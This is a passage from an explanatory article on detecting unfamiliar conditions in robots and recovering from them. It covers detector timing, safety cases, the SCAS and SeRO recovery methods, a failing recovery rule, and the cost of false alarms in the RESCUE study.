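Suppose the robot will carry parts around a factory. The developers define its operating domain as level indoor floors with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and loads of up to 5 kilograms. They can't list every surprise, but they can work out what kinds of change to detect. Spilled oil or a worn motor would change the effect of a step, while a push from a passing worker could leave the robot in an unfamiliar state, such as kneeling, without changing its motors or the floor. They therefore install one detector for changes in dynamics and another for unfamiliar states, and calibrate both on complete normal runs.

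The robot's fallback is to bend its knees and lower itself to the floor. The developers test this in a simulator by starting the manoeuvre later and later after a slip, as Haider and colleagues did with the frozen arm. Suppose the robot would normally hit the floor 60 steps after its foot first slips on oil, and the manoeuvre works only if it begins at least 35 steps before impact. The detector then has 25 steps, or 0.2 seconds, to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum set for one false alarm an hour needs about 26 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so it would often be too late for a slip that causes a shift of that size. The developers can accept more false alarms, find a faster manoeuvre or make the robot walk more slowly near machines that leak.

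These choices become part of a safety case, the documented evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". For the factory robot, the requirement could be to detect 95% of slips within 25 steps, with at most one false alarm in ten hours.

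They also want developers to plan the immediate action after an alarm, an assessment of its impact and a repair. An operator may take over, or the system may switch to a safe mode with reduced performance. After a lasting change, developers may need to retrain the policy and the detector and revise the safety case. Existing research only partly supports this work. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report how long a detector takes to run and even fewer that consider the worst case. They also judge uncertainty estimates from ensembles or dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, so developers cannot rely on many published detectors alone for those uses.

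### Returning to familiar states

If the robot is kneeling but its body and the floor are normal, it may be able to get up and continue. A developer can prepare it for this during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways an agent reaches states outside its dataset: it takes an unfamiliar action, it gets there by chance, or something such as wind or a person disturbs it.

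Their method, SCAS, takes a recorded state s and its successor s', adds random noise to s to produce an unfamiliar state ŝ, and trains the policy π to move from ŝ towards s'. A dynamics model M, learned from the dataset, predicts where each action leads. Training reduces the average of

exp(α(V(s') − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ,π(ŝ)) − s'‖²,

where V is the estimated value of a state and α controls how much value matters. With α = 1, a recorded step that raises the value by 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. The policy therefore learns to return to good states, not just familiar ones. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained policies to prefer actions that restore the dataset's distribution of states.

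Mao and colleagues tested SCAS on twelve locomotion datasets. Its scores totaled 810, compared with 709 for Conservative Q-Learning and 607 for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The hopper robot accounts for 90 of the 101 points by which SCAS beat Conservative Q-Learning. In a more relevant test, Mao and colleagues added random noise to the actions for part of each episode. SCAS scored higher than three other algorithms, and its performance dropped less. But the noise was temporary, so the robot's dynamics were back to normal when it had to recover.

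In *SeRO*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) instead retrain the agent after it has failed. They placed four simulated robots on their backs or face down, positions absent from training. The walker's average return was 4,070 in its usual conditions and 576 when it started face down.

SeRO uses dropout to estimate the agent's distance d from familiar states, on a scale from 0 to 1. In unfamiliar states the agent receives a reward proportional to −d, which increases as it gets closer to familiar states. In familiar states it receives its usual reward, and a penalty weighted by 1 − d keeps its actions near those of the original policy so that it doesn't forget how to walk. All four robots learned to right themselves and regained their original performance. Retraining with only the usual reward failed on all four, and the four-legged robot learned to move without righting itself.

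SeRO takes many attempts, so a fallen robot in a factory can't use it as an emergency response. It also works only if the robot is physically able to get up and the estimated distance from familiar conditions shrinks as the robot returns to them. In the grid tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues, dropout's uncertainty sometimes fell as conditions became less familiar, so using it as the distance estimate would reward the robot for moving further away from them.

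A separate recovery policy can respond to an alarm immediately. *SEVI* (2026) trains one on 150 human-guided recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for plugging in a USB connector with a real robot. High epistemic uncertainty triggers the policy during execution. But the recovery policy may also face unfamiliar states. *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out that tests usually start from positions sampled by the designer, while a robot may reach harder ones, such as lying face down.

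### When the way back no longer works

Recovery methods that rely on a dynamics model assume that actions still have their old effects. Suppose a recovery rule for the cart in the earlier examples uses the old model, s' = 0.9s + a, to return the cart to its mark in one step. From s = 2, the rule gives a = −1.8. If the model still holds, the cart lands on the mark on average.

An aggressive recovery can be worse than none. If the coefficient has changed from 0.9 to −0.1, the same push sends the cart to −0.2 − 1.8 = −2. The rule then pushes with 1.8, which sends the cart back to 2, and the cart keeps alternating between the two positions. The ordinary policy, a = −0.4s, would have taken the cart to −1, then 0.5, then −0.25.

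However, the first recovery step also reveals the problem. An estimate of the coefficient from one step at s = 2 has a standard error of 0.1/2 = 0.05, which is much smaller than the coefficient's change of 1. A recovery controller should therefore compare the result of its first action with the model's prediction before it takes another. For the kneeling robot, the first action could be a small movement of one leg. If the leg responds normally, the robot can try to get up. Otherwise, it should stay down and call a technician.

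SeRO could fail in a related way. If a motor weakens while the robot is in a familiar posture, d stays small, so the penalty keeps the policy close to its old actions even though they may need to change.

When the dynamics have changed, the controller has to re-estimate its model, adapt its policy or stop. Re-estimation suits a change with a known form, such as lower friction, provided the policy can handle the new value. A policy trained to adapt needs no alarm for a value inside its randomised training range. Outside that range, adaptation may take longer than the emergency allows. The legged robot that learned to cross an oiled sheet needed about 30 minutes of real data, so in an emergency it would have needed a safe way to stop first.

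### The price of stopping

Stopping can cause an accident. A walking robot that cuts power in mid-stride will fall, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Haider and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle may slow down in an unknown situation but must never crash. The safe response therefore depends on the machine's current state, and the fallback needs its own tests in unfamiliar conditions.

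Even a harmless stop has a downside. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it in simulated tasks for robot arms that learned from demonstrations. When an alarm goes off, the robot abandons the attempt, resets and starts again. The paper counts a reset as 1 and a typical successful run of 97 steps as 0.1. For one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 of every 1,000 runs would fail. A monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress catches 121 of these and stops them 87 steps early on average. Each early stop saves the equivalent of 0.09 resets, or about 11 resets per 1,000 runs.

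Each false alarm adds about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat a run that would have succeeded. The monitor's savings therefore offset only nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which added 78 resets. Even for an ideal monitor that detected every failure immediately, the savings would offset a false-alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3%.

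This calculation assumes that failure wastes time but breaks nothing. All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit. The monitor would break even if the alarm came before any damage and each failure it caught would otherwise have caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. This could easily be true for a robot that carries glass.

A gentler response can make a false alarm less harmful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried a short script in which the arm pauses, lowers and releases any object it holds, and backs away before the policy resumes. Of 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, 14 contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Running the script first raised that number to 33. Replacing a reset with the script cut the extra penalty from using the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than ignoring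 the alarms.

The script could also do harm. With a version of the policy weakened by stronger action noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Developers therefore need to test the fallback with the policy and fault it is meant for.

Hodge and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that a moderate score only slows the robot and a high score makes it lower itself to the floor. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the detector more time to gather evidence before the robot has to stop.
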